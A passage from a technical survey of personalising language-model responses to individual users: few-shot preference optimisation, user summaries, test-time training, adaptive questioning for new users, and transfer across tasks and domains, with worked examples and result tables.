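Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), from Singh and colleagues, has no separate encoder. It writes a user's pairs into the prompt as text, marks which response she preferred, and adds the new question. The objective is the meta-learning one, with the support pairs S in the prompt:

min over θ of the average, over users and over draws of N support pairs S and one query pair, of L(θ; query pair | S)

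For L, their best results came from a loss called IPO:

L = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = log [π_θ(y⁺ | x, S) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x, S) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained writes a response, and π_ref is the same probability under the model it started from. Training therefore makes the language model itself more likely to write what the user would prefer, without a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap h grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap. With β = 0.1, one of the values they tried, this target gap is 5, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one should rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148.

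They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on their synthetic preferences. For Roleplay, the task with 1,500 invented people, a language model that knew each person's description compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. These are the win rates on unseen users and questions:

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model with examples in its prompt | 63.2% |
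| VPL | 67.3% |
| Pooled model (IPO without examples) | 72.4% |
| FSPO, 8 examples | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

Pooled training alone raised the win rate from 50% to 72.4%, more than two-thirds of FSPO's gain with eight examples. FSPO won 65.7% of comparisons with one example, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so it needed more than four examples to beat the pooled model.

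Singh and colleagues then tested the Roleplay model on 50 people recruited online. Each person chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and these choices served as the examples. For 11 further questions, they chose between FSPO's response and a baseline's. People preferred FSPO 68% of the time over the original model and 72% of the time over a model fine-tuned on varied responses. Length, formatting and number of viewpoints are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers instructed the original model to match FSPO's length and plain formatting, and made sure that both responses offered the same number of viewpoints.

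However, neither baseline was a pooled model trained on preferences. On synthetic users, such a model beat the original model 72.4% of the time without any information about the individual user. The win rates with real people could therefore come entirely from responses that are better for everyone. Testing this would require participants to compare FSPO with the pooled model, or with FSPO given a stranger's answers.

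Singh and colleagues compared FSPO with a pooled model on real people's choices in PRISM. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences and the pooled model 61.7%, a gain of 21 points. Cai and colleagues' meta-learned reward model gained 0.7 points on the same dataset. Singh and colleagues do not describe how they divided each person's conversations, so the same responses may have appeared in both the examples and the test pairs. Their experiment needs to be repeated with whole conversations held out, because the gain is so much larger than Cai and colleagues'.

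### Writing a description of the user

A model can also describe the user in words before it responds. FSPO does this with user description rationalization (RAT), in which the model writes a description based on the examples, then answers the question using both the description and the examples. Singh and colleagues trained the description step on pairs of descriptions, training the model to prefer the one closer in meaning to the true description. True descriptions exist only for invented people, so this training can't use real users directly.

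With RAT, FSPO won 90.3% of comparisons, almost the same as the 90.9% for the original model given the true description. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that RAT effectively recovers the description, but their sample output suggests that it recovers only part of it. The true persona is the 53-year-old woman mentioned earlier, a travel writer. The generated description omits her age and work and presents her as a thoughtful nature lover who cares more about people than possessions. The 90.9% is also not an upper limit, because the original model had no preference training. FSPO may have less information about the user but score about as well because it is better at writing responses that the judge likes.

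Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, present PLUS, a method that doesn't need true descriptions. It trains a summariser with reinforcement learning at the same time as a reward model that uses the summaries. The summaries can draw on past conversations as well as preference pairs. They report that reward model accuracy improved by 11% to 77% over the Bradley–Terry model. With a PLUS summary, GPT-4o's responses won 72% of comparisons against its default ones. Here too, the default response is a weak baseline, because a summary of the average user might also have improved on it.

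In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how to train a summariser without reference summaries. Their system samples several summaries of a user's preferences and uses each in turn to compute the preference loss on pairs the user has labelled. A summary gets a higher reward if it helps the language model separate the preferred response from the rejected one. A further penalty keeps the summariser close to its original behaviour. The summaries became shorter during training although the objective did not penalise length, perhaps because only content that predicts preferences is rewarded.

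*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that writes out its judgement. The model derives a persona and a scoring rubric from the user's answers, then evaluates responses against them. The method also groups users into prototypes and adds the preferences of similar users to a new user's own, making it a written counterpart to the shared base reward functions. It improved on earlier methods by about 2.3% on average, and combining several scoring schemes for each user added about 3%.

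### How much N answers can reveal

N two-way choices can distinguish at most 2^N users, so FSPO's eight examples can distinguish at most 256. Distinguishing all 1,500 invented users in Roleplay would take at least 11 examples, since ten can distinguish only 1,024. FSPO can still do well on Roleplay because it doesn't need to identify the user, only the preferences that matter for the next question.

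Real answers carry less than one bit each, because people are inconsistent. Suppose the population splits evenly between the two choices, but someone who knew a particular user perfectly could predict her choice 80% of the time. Each answer then gives at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about her, where 0.72 is the entropy of an 80–20 choice in bits. Eight such answers give at most 2.2 bits, enough to distinguish fewer than five equally common kinds of user. An answer that nearly everyone gives is even less informative than one of these.

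A written description of the user has the same limit. It may be easier for the language model to use than eight pairs of responses, but anything in it that the user's choices don't support comes from the model's general assumptions about people. In the example above, the model had to guess the travel writer's outlook from a handful of choices. A user's own prompts can also provide information, since a person who asks about pensions is probably not a teenager. But if everybody judges the same pairs, only the choices are informative about each user.

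### Testing whether the models use the labels

The choices can only help if the model uses the labels that record them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) tests this by reversing selected labels in the examples while leaving the text of the responses unchanged. Some reversals would describe a user who doesn't exist, so the reversed examples must match at least one kind of user in the dataset. Every kind they match must also prefer the other response in the test pair, so that the reversal should change the answer. The test counts only pairs that the model judged correctly at first, so a model that used the labels properly would change its prediction every time.

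The models with examples in their input changed the original prediction 14% of the time on average. They were versions of two small language models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, trained on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM with four example pairs per user.

The models made some use of the examples. On UF-P-2, the Qwen model's training accuracy was 48% without examples and 97% with them, but its test accuracy was only 53%, barely above chance. It had probably learned to recognise training cases by the text of their examples, which does not help with new cases. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels did not fix the problem. The instruction raised the share of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 and lowered it from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

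The 86% figure comes from models that had largely failed to adapt in the first place. On UF-P-2, a model that ignored the labels would have an accuracy of 50% and never change a prediction, and the tested models came close to this. The test did not include FSPO, which uses a larger model, eight examples and far more training data. Running the same reversal on Roleplay users would show whether FSPO's gain over the pooled model comes from the labels.

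### Writing the labels into the weights

*Using Context Is Not Enough* addresses this problem with preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), the method from the previous section that changes one matrix, W, in some of the reward model's layers. For each labeled comparison, it adds η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to W, where η is the step size, v is a direction linked to high reward, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses. The label determines which representation is added and which is subtracted, so the model doesn't have to learn what "preferred" means from text.

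The effect on a new pair, A and B, is easiest to see with a single adapted layer. After all the updates, the gap between their scores has changed by:

c × Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · (k_A − k_B)

Here c is a positive constant when v points along the reward direction. Each earlier answer therefore contributes to the gap between A and B, and it contributes more if its pair differed in the same way as the new one. Let c = 0.5 and let A and B differ by (1, 0). If the user's two earlier pairs differed by (2, 1) and (−1, 3), they contribute 2 and −1 before scaling by c, so the gap changes by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in A's favour. Reversing both labels changes the gap by −0.5 instead.

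Reversing the labels doesn't always change the prediction, because it also depends on the shared model's scores before adaptation. If those scores favour A by 0.8, the adapted gap is 1.3 with the original labels and 0.3 with the reversed ones, so the model picks A either way. In the reversal test, P-TTT changed its prediction 78% of the time.

Training scores the adapted model on other pairs from the same user and updates all the shared parameters, as in MAML's outer loop. In two ablations on the Qwen model, accuracy depended on the design of the update. Accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1% when the researchers replaced the preference objective with one for predicting the next word, and to 59.5% when they updated the matrix at every token instead of once per response.

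The table gives test accuracy with four answers per user. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen2.5 0.5B and the second for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| Examples in the input | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| PLUS | 51.8 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 58.7 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| GPO | 50.5 / 50.8 | 55.4 / 56.6 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
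| VPL | 50.2 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 58.6 | 50.1 / 50.0 |
| SPL | 52.7 / 50.6 | 58.8 / 59.2 | 50.2 / 50.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

P-TTT beat the next best method by 2.3 to 5.9 points, and MRM came second in five of the six comparisons. Only these two methods use a fixed rule to turn the labels into a change of parameters. The methods that have to learn from examples how to use the labels mostly stayed close to the pooled model.

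The low scores of the other methods may partly reflect how the researchers trained them. VPL reached 74.8% on UF-P-2 in Poddar and colleagues' experiments but 50.2% in these, and the large gains reported for PLUS fell to about two points or less. VPL is known to be fragile. Kim and Kim found that, on a simple dataset about pets, it scored 99.7% with one Llama model and 75.3% with a larger one.

The table also provides little evidence about unseen users. In UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the test users are of the same two or four types as the training users. PersonalLLM's test set has 120 simulated users, 100 of whom were also in the training set. The other 20 supply half of the test pairs, but the reported accuracy combines both groups.

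### Choosing an approach

For a user who has given no answers, a pooled model is the sensible default, and a network whose training included empty support sets gives much the same predictions. With one to four answers, the evidence favours methods with a built-in rule, such as P-TTT or a small adjustment to user weights, while FSPO didn't beat the pooled model. With about eight, examples in the input or a written description become better options, especially if the system has to write responses as well as score them. With dozens, fitting a few user weights takes less computation than putting all the answers into every prompt, and the estimates become more reliable as answers are added.

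These recommendations are based mostly on evidence from simulated users. Among real people, Cai and colleagues found that adapting poorly was worse than not adapting, so a developer should first check that any of these methods beats the pooled model.

The approaches also differ in what a system has to store and recompute:

| Approach | Stored for each user | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the input | The pairs and choices as text | Every request includes all the examples |
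| User vector (VPL, neural processes) | A list of numbers | One pass through the encoder after new answers |
| Written description | A short text | One summary after new answers, then a slightly longer prompt |
| User weights (MRM) | Two numbers | One gradient step after new answers |
| P-TTT | The change to W in each adapted layer | One pass through the model after new answers |

Eight pairs of 250-word responses would add 4,000 words to every request. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that their summaries shortened this text by up to a factor of ten. P-TTT scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the examples in its input, because it drops the examples after updating its weights. The vector v is the same for all users, so for each user a system needs to store only the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻ in each adapted layer, rather than the full matrix.

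A written description is the easiest form for a user to inspect and correct. Nam and colleagues list this transparency as an advantage of PLUS. A description also works with any language model, including a commercial one that the developer can't modify. A user vector works only with the model it was trained with, so a developer who changes models has to train a new encoder.

Privacy can be a reason to avoid readable descriptions. Anyone who obtains one learns something about the person, and a developer who sends it to another company's model shares it with that company. The description may also include sensitive traits that the model inferred and the user never mentioned. Singh and colleagues suggest that a developer can exclude identifying details when constructing such a profile, for instance in a medical assistant. Raw examples can be even more revealing if the user wrote the prompts.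 If everyone answers the same fixed set of questions, the system stores only each user's choices, at one bit per question.

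## Choosing what to ask a new user

The methods so far learn from whatever answers a newcomer has given. A system that chooses its own questions can learn more from each answer, because preferences tend to be correlated. If earlier users who wanted detailed explanations usually wanted worked examples too, a newcomer's answer about detail is also evidence about whether they want examples.

### The information gain of a question

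Suppose 70% of earlier users are of type 1 and 30% are of type 2. Question A, "Do you want detailed explanations?", gets a yes from 90% of type 1 and 20% of type 2. Question B, "Do you like bullet points?", gets a yes from 60% and 50%. If a newcomer says yes to A, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is of type 1:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 = 0.91

If she says no, the belief falls to 0.07 / 0.31 = 0.23. Question B barely changes the belief, which becomes 0.74 after a yes and 0.65 after a no.

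The information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy of this belief, on average. The entropy is 0.881 bits at the start, 0.426 after a yes to A and 0.771 after a no. Since 69% of newcomers say yes, the gain from A is:

0.881 − (0.69 × 0.426 + 0.31 × 0.771) = 0.348 bits

Question B yields 0.006 bits of information. Nearly all the unpredictability in its answers comes from differences among users of the same type, so the answer is little help in predicting anything else. A system that asked the question with the least predictable answer would still choose B, since 57% of newcomers say yes to it, compared with 69% for A.

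Suppose 80% of type 1 users and 30% of type 2 users want worked examples. Before any question, the chance that a new user wants them is 65%. It rises to 76% if the user answers yes to A and falls to 41% if the user answers no, even though the system has not asked about examples.

### CAPE

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system built on this idea. Each task has 15 criteria on which users may differ, such as humour, storytelling or formal definitions, and a typical simulated user cares about two to four of them.

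CAPE first learns from earlier users' complete profiles. For each criterion, it fits a linear regression that predicts a user's preference from her other answers. Together, the regressions have about 12,000 parameters. CAPE then asks a new user five questions, which she answers on a scale from 1 to 5 or with "no strong preference". After each answer, it updates its predictions for every criterion and uses them to choose the next question. The regressions' parameters don't change for the new user. Finally, GPT-4.1 writes a response from the predicted profile.

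The researchers compared CAPE with an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned which questions to ask by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. In the table, a response written with no information about the user scores 0%, and one written from her true profile scores 100%.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
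| Earlier users' average preferences, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

Reinforcement learning used only one score, given at the end of each conversation, so it was unclear which question had helped. With 360,360 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order, learning from such scores is slow. On mathematics, the model trained this way ended up asking everyone the same questions. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE asked them different follow-ups 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for reinforcement learning.

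CAPE averages 12 points above reinforcement learning but only 5 above asking nothing. Most of that 5-point lead comes from the learned correlations, since the questions improved very little on the average profile without them. When the correlations were used, even random questions scored within about 0.01 of the best selection rule on a five-point scale. Bose and colleagues expect careful selection to matter more when a system can ask only a few of many possible questions. All their users were simulated and answered consistently, so real people would probably gain less from five questions.

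### Asking about concrete features

The wording of a question also affects how much the answer reveals. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyses PRISM, whose participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness before talking to any model. Adding these ratings to a pooled model did not detectably improve its predictions. The average rating was 89 out of 100 for factuality and 90 for helpfulness, so the ratings do little to tell people apart.

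Participants' written feedback was more useful. Those who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length when rating later conversations. Using such requests from a person's other conversations raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.13 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). It may therefore be better to ask a new user "Would you like shorter answers?" than "How important is helpfulness to you?" However, participants volunteered these requests, and the study did not test asking users directly. The gain in accuracy was also small compared with the 1.11 points from a better pooled model.

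### Before the first answer

When data from earlier users exist, the natural starting belief about a new user is the average preference and how much people vary around it. A new product has no such data, so *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to supply the starting belief instead.

The language model estimates trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, rather than predicting choices directly. If the estimate is 30 francs, each minute is worth half a franc, so a train that is 20 minutes faster and 8 francs more expensive is worth 2 francs more to the traveller overall. The method converts these estimates into the mean of a normal distribution over the user's weights, then uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution after each choice.

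Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of real people's choices, with 100 test users in each. The table shows accuracy before the first choice.

| Choice | No information | Language model | Language model with facts about the user | Earlier users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% |
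| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% |

The first column overstates the gains on the two travel datasets, because an uninformed belief scored below random guessing on them. The language model still helped on all seven datasets.

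The advantage of starting with a language model's belief often disappears quickly. After one choice, a learner that started with no information was just as accurate on London trips, beer and electric cars. The language model's belief kept a lead of 2 to 4 points on Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards. The advantage shrinks partly because this belief contains no information about which preferences go together, so each answer affects few other predictions. When Arcanjo and colleagues added the pattern of variation estimated from earlier users, learning was faster on six of the seven datasets.

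They also measured how many users would have to be surveyed to match the language model's belief. The belief matched a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people on a measure that penalises overconfident predictions. On accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about six people, except on beer, where it matched about 65. The method is therefore useful mainly for a product's first users. The datasets cover trains, cars and beer, and the results may differ for choices between AI responses.

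### Guessing from demographics

A system may know a new user's age, gender or country before asking any questions, and there is some evidence that such facts matter. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity played a significant role in how crowdsourced annotators judged fairness in content moderation. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven language models a demographic profile of the user, which brought the answers of five of them closer to the average values of the user's group.

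A real difference between groups can be of little help in predicting one person's preference. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group prefer a formal tone. A survey of 1,500 people from each group would easily detect the difference, but guessing a person's preference from her group would be right only 55% of the time. Knowing her group provides 0.007 bits of information about her preference, about as much as question B.

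The evidence on AI responses fits this. In the PRISM reanalysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, adding demographics and experience with AI to the pooled model lowered its accuracy by 0.55 points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85). *Alignment by Stereotyping* also found that a conversation with the user preserved what was distinctive about her better than a profile did.

Facts about a user can be more useful when they are closely tied to the choice being predicted. In the Agentic-Priors experiments, adding facts about users to a model fitted to earlier users' choices raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points on London trips and beer, but by less than 2 points on the other datasets. The London data include whether a person has a driving licence, and the beer data include what a person usually drinks. When the language model received facts about users without any choice data, its accuracy fell on four of the seven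 datasets.

Demographic information can also trigger a model's own biases. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), researchers changed only the demographic attribute in a prompt, and the reward model scored the same response systematically higher when the attribute was white or male. A developer who uses demographics should therefore check that they improve predictions on held-out people, and let the user's own answers quickly outweigh them. Some people may also object to a system that infers their tastes from their demographics.

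### Learning from the responses themselves

A system can also learn a user's preferences without a questionnaire by showing two responses and recording which one the user picks. However, the user may dislike a response that the system shows to learn about her.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measured this in a simulated tutoring service. The system starts with no data, and students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching personas, such as a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a concise cheat-sheet, and the student chooses between their answers.

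Regret is the total amount by which the two displayed answers fall short of the student's best one. If her best answer is worth 1.0 and the system shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Because the two answers must differ, even a perfect system has to show her second-best answer alongside her best. If the second-best is worth 0.9, then 0.1 of the regret is unavoidable and the remaining 0.4 is excess regret.

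The CODuel method fits a mixture of bell curves to earlier students' preferences. It uses this mixture as its initial belief about each new student, then shifts that belief towards the curves that best explain her choices. The table shows what share of random selection's excess regret each method removed for three sets of new students.

| Method | Eight written profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
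|---|---|---|---|
| Same two personas for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning each student from scratch | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Each student's best linear model, fitted in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Earlier students' data thus improved adaptation by 17 to 18 points. The mixture was unnecessary, because a single bell curve with an estimated spread did equally well in development tests. That is the two-level model, which pulls each newcomer's estimate towards the population. Choosing pairs for the information they would later provide reduced excess regret by only 0.5% compared with showing the two personas that looked best, and the difference was not statistically significant.

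A language model played the students. It agreed with two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of 204 comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 70%. This is evidence that the model can simulate a student from a written profile, but real students may differ from each other less sharply than the profiles do.

### When to stop asking

Each answer usually leaves less to learn about the user, so a system can stop asking when even the best remaining question is expected to reveal too little. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) stops when the expected information from that question falls below a set fraction of the first question's.

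In the two-type example, question A gives 0.348 bits of information about the user's type. The question about worked examples then gives 0.065 bits after a yes, or 19% as much, and 0.133 bits after a no, or 38%. With a threshold of 25%, the system would stop after a yes and ask the question about worked examples after a no. VISTA applies the same rule to the information a question gives about the answers VISTA needs to predict, rather than about the user's type.

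Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on 848 unseen American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. One question provided 43.5% of the accuracy gain available from a person's full set of answers, and two provided 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions, having achieved 93.5% of the gain. Asking ten questions instead added only 0.32 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

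A few questions were enough because answers to such surveys are strongly correlated. The main dimension the model learned ran from religious and traditional values to secular ones and covered many topics. On PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions but achieved only 62.5% of the gain.

Using a user's answers can also make predictions worse. On PrimeX, personalisation helped overall but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when the person held the majority view. A system therefore needs to decide when to stop asking and whether the answers justify departing from the average prediction.

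### A newcomer who resembles nobody

Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the possibilities a model contains. If a new user belongs to neither type in the example, the probabilities of types 1 and 2 still add up to 1, and the system may become confident in whichever type fits her slightly better, though both fit badly.

CODuel reduces this risk by adding a very broad bell curve for users unlike any seen so far. This curve's share of the starting belief after n users is at least 20 / (20 + n), which is 50% after 20 users and 10% after 180. Suppose the share is 10%, and a newcomer gives five answers that each had only a 20% chance under every known type but a 50% chance under the broad curve. The odds in favour of the broad curve are multiplied by (0.5 / 0.2)⁵, or about 98, and its share rises to 92%. The system then relies almost entirely on her own answers, so it needs more of them.

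The broad curve protects an unusual individual, but sometimes earlier users as a whole are a poor guide. CODuel therefore compares its predictions for past users with and without the population model. It uses the population model only after at least eight users, and only while that model predicts better. Puech and colleagues tested this check on simulated users who shared no structure. CODuel without the check had 13% more excess regret than learning each user from scratch, which is negative transfer, and adding the check brought the difference within 1%.

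## Predicting preferences in new tasks and topics

A system that predicts a user's preferences well may still have to predict her answer to a question unlike any she has answered, as when Ana turned from cooking to tenancy law. Her earlier answers may or may not help predict the new one.

### A feature that never varied

In the worked example of MAML, one answer moved a user's weight on warmth from 0 to 0.73. Suppose the reward model also counts the safety warnings in a response, and the two responses she compared had the same number. The difference between them is then (−1, 2, 0), and the gradient is −0.731 × (−1, 2, 0) = (0.731, −1.462, 0). The last entry is zero, so her weight on warnings stays at the population's value. It would stay there after two hundred more answers if the responses in each pair had the same number of warnings. When she first asks about mixing cleaning products, the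 model would predict her preference for warnings as if she were the average person.

Data from earlier users can improve on that assumption. If the weights on warmth and warnings have a correlation of 0.6 among those users and vary equally, and her weight on detail is unrelated to both, the best guess is that her weight on warnings lies above the average by:

0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44

This guess is weak. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variation in the weight on warnings, so 64% would remain even if the system knew her weight on warmth exactly. Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the average weight on warnings is 0.5. The estimate of her weight on warnings rises from 0.5 to 0.94, and the predicted chance that she picks a response with one extra warning rises from 62% to 72%. But the weight on warnings still has a standard deviation of 0.8 among people with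 her taste for warmth, so about one in eight of them would prefer fewer warnings.

A MAML step on three separate weights does not use the correlation, but shared base functions can store it. If one function gives 1 point for warmth and 0.6 for each warning, raising a user's weight on it by 0.73 adds 0.44 to the value of each warning. Either way, the system can learn the correlation only from earlier users who compared responses with different numbers of warnings.

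### New tasks for a robot

Hejna and Sadigh were apparently the first to learn rewards from preferences with MAML, and they tested it on new tasks rather than new users. Each preference compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour. The reward model scores every time step, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the clips' total scores. An earlier method, PEBBLE, trains the same kind of reward model from scratch for each task and needed up to 50,000 comparisons for a single task.

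The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The earlier data covered ten tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. A program labelled them using each task's known reward. The robot then faced six new tasks, such as closing a window and opening a drawer. While it practised, the system regularly collected more comparisons. After each batch, it reset the reward model to its meta-learned starting point and adapted it again to all the new comparisons so far.

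With 200 to 2,500 comparisons per task, a twentieth of the number PEBBLE usually uses, the robot solved almost all of the new tasks nearly every time. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number. The twentyfold reduction doesn't count the 1.5 million earlier comparisons, which required no human labeling because a program could label them. For opinions of AI responses, people have to supply the earlier data.

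Hejna and Sadigh also tested a version that started from the meta-learned parameters and kept training as answers arrived, without ever resetting to them. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. They explain that the clips change as the robot improves, so a model that keeps training from its last state doesn't get the full benefit of its starting point. The same may apply to a chat assistant whose user moves from topic to topic.

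One expert then replaced the program and answered 36 to 100 comparisons for each trained robot. The pairs of clips on which copies of the reward model disagreed most should in theory be the most informative, but they often looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and chose more of the pairs at random. With these answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window. It made progress on closing a door, probably because slamming the arm into the door works, whereas the meta-learned reward pushed the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh consider this a case where the earlier tasks constrained the new one too much.

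Four people also trained a simulated two-joint arm, giving 48 answers for each method, and the meta-learned reward did better for all four. Performance began to fall once a person's answers agreed with the assigned goal less than 75% of the time. A physical arm using rewards learned from artificial answers in simulation stopped about 6 cm from its targets, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. The researchers had defined success as stopping within 2.5 cm. They expect learning from scratch to beat adapting when a new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

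*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* uses a different kind of meta-learning and focuses on handling wrong answers. Its method, ANOLE, keeps a pool of candidate tasks and counts how often each one conflicts with the person's answers. A single conflict doesn't eliminate a candidate, because the person may have made a mistake. Instead, ANOLE gives each candidate a volume, which is the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out if that candidate were the true task.

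ANOLE gives each candidate task a volume, which is the number of patterns of right and wrong answers still possible if that task is the true one. With ten questions and at most two wrong answers, every candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After one question, the volume falls to 46 for a candidate that agrees with the answer and to 10 for one that disagrees. ANOLE asks the question that splits the pool's total volume most evenly. Ten answers have 1,024 possible patterns, so they can identify one task with certainty among at most 18 candidates (1,024 / 56, rounded down).

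In simulations with ten questions and a 20% error rate, ANOLE beat a search that discards a candidate after one conflicting answer. With no errors, the two did equally well. A human participant made mistakes in 6.2% of answers. ANOLE assumes that only the goal changes, so it would not cover new tasks in which the robot's surroundings also work differently.

Later researchers often used a pretrained model's general knowledge instead of a set of earlier tasks. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model learns from comparisons in its input, and it needed less than a thirtieth as many simulated preferences as traditional methods. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a model trained on images and text supplements human feedback, and a robot matched PEBBLE's performance with half as many labels. Researchers also applied MAML to language models, treating languages or users as the tasks.

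### From one domain to another

A person's reviews of one kind of product can help predict their ratings of another. In *MemoryCD*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used real customers' Amazon reviews to test how well language models predict the stars each customer would give to home and kitchen goods. Without any history, GPT-5 was off by 0.43 stars on average. When it was given the same customers' electronics reviews, the error fell to 0.30. Their book reviews helped little. With all the available reviews, covering books, electronics and personal care, the error was 0.35, better than with no history but worse than with electronics alone.

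Part of the gain may come from learning how generously a customer rates, which would not help predict which of two products she prefers. But that habit should also appear in her book reviews, so it does not easily explain why electronics reviews helped so much more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that buyers judge electronics and kitchen goods by similar qualities, such as brand and durability. These customers also had long histories, so the results concern people the system already had a lot of data on.

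A person's preferences in one domain can also help predict their preferences in another when both reflect the same personality trait. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a language model received five of a person's preferences from unrelated domains and had to predict another. Accuracy was 46.25% when the five reflected various traits and 82.5% when they all reflected the same trait as the preference being predicted. Adding preferences that reflected other traits to the matching ones lowered accuracy. The researchers had already labelled every preference with its trait, but a deployed system would have to identify which of a user's earlier answers are relevant to the new topic.

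*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained for this adaptation. Each training task was one user in one domain, and the inner loop changed a small set of added parameters. Wang, Han and colleagues tested the model on five domains absent from training, including politics, finance and food. The table shows how often the benchmark's evaluator preferred the model's response to a reference response as they added components one at a time.

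| Version | No examples from the new domain | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written description of the user | 55.8% | 59.3% |
| Plus a representation of the domain | 59.0% | 63.4% |
| Plus a meta-learned starting point | 59.2% | 68.4% |
| Plus a pull towards the start that weakens with evidence | 59.5% | 73.2% |

Meta-learning added 5 points with five examples and almost nothing without any, so its benefit came from adapting to the examples. The method in the last row adds a penalty on moving away from the starting point, divided by the number of examples K. Because the loss is an average over the examples, multiplying the objective by K gives the summed loss plus a penalty whose weight does not depend on K. Apart from some further adjustments, this is the rule of the two-level model. Without the division by K, the win rate fell to 69.6%.

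Accuracy still drops in new domains. The full method won 79.4% of comparisons in familiar domains and about 6 points less in new ones, while the strongest competing method dropped by 13 points. For users with no history at all, the method won 43.5%, compared with 20.7% for the next best method and 5.1% for the unmodified model. The method had no information to tell these users apart, so this gain came from learning what suits the domain and people in general.

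A model may instead transfer the skill of inferring tastes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a language model on the histories of about 435,000 users of a Chinese short-video platform. It learned to predict whether a user would like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next video. Without further training, it then read 50 reviews by an English-language reviewer and predicted how many stars that person gave something new. The five ratings were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

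| Accuracy on the exact star rating | Books | Films | New York venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general language model | 26.3% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Best other specialised method | 29.0% | 31.1% | 25.7% |
| Trained on short-video behaviour | 32.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% |

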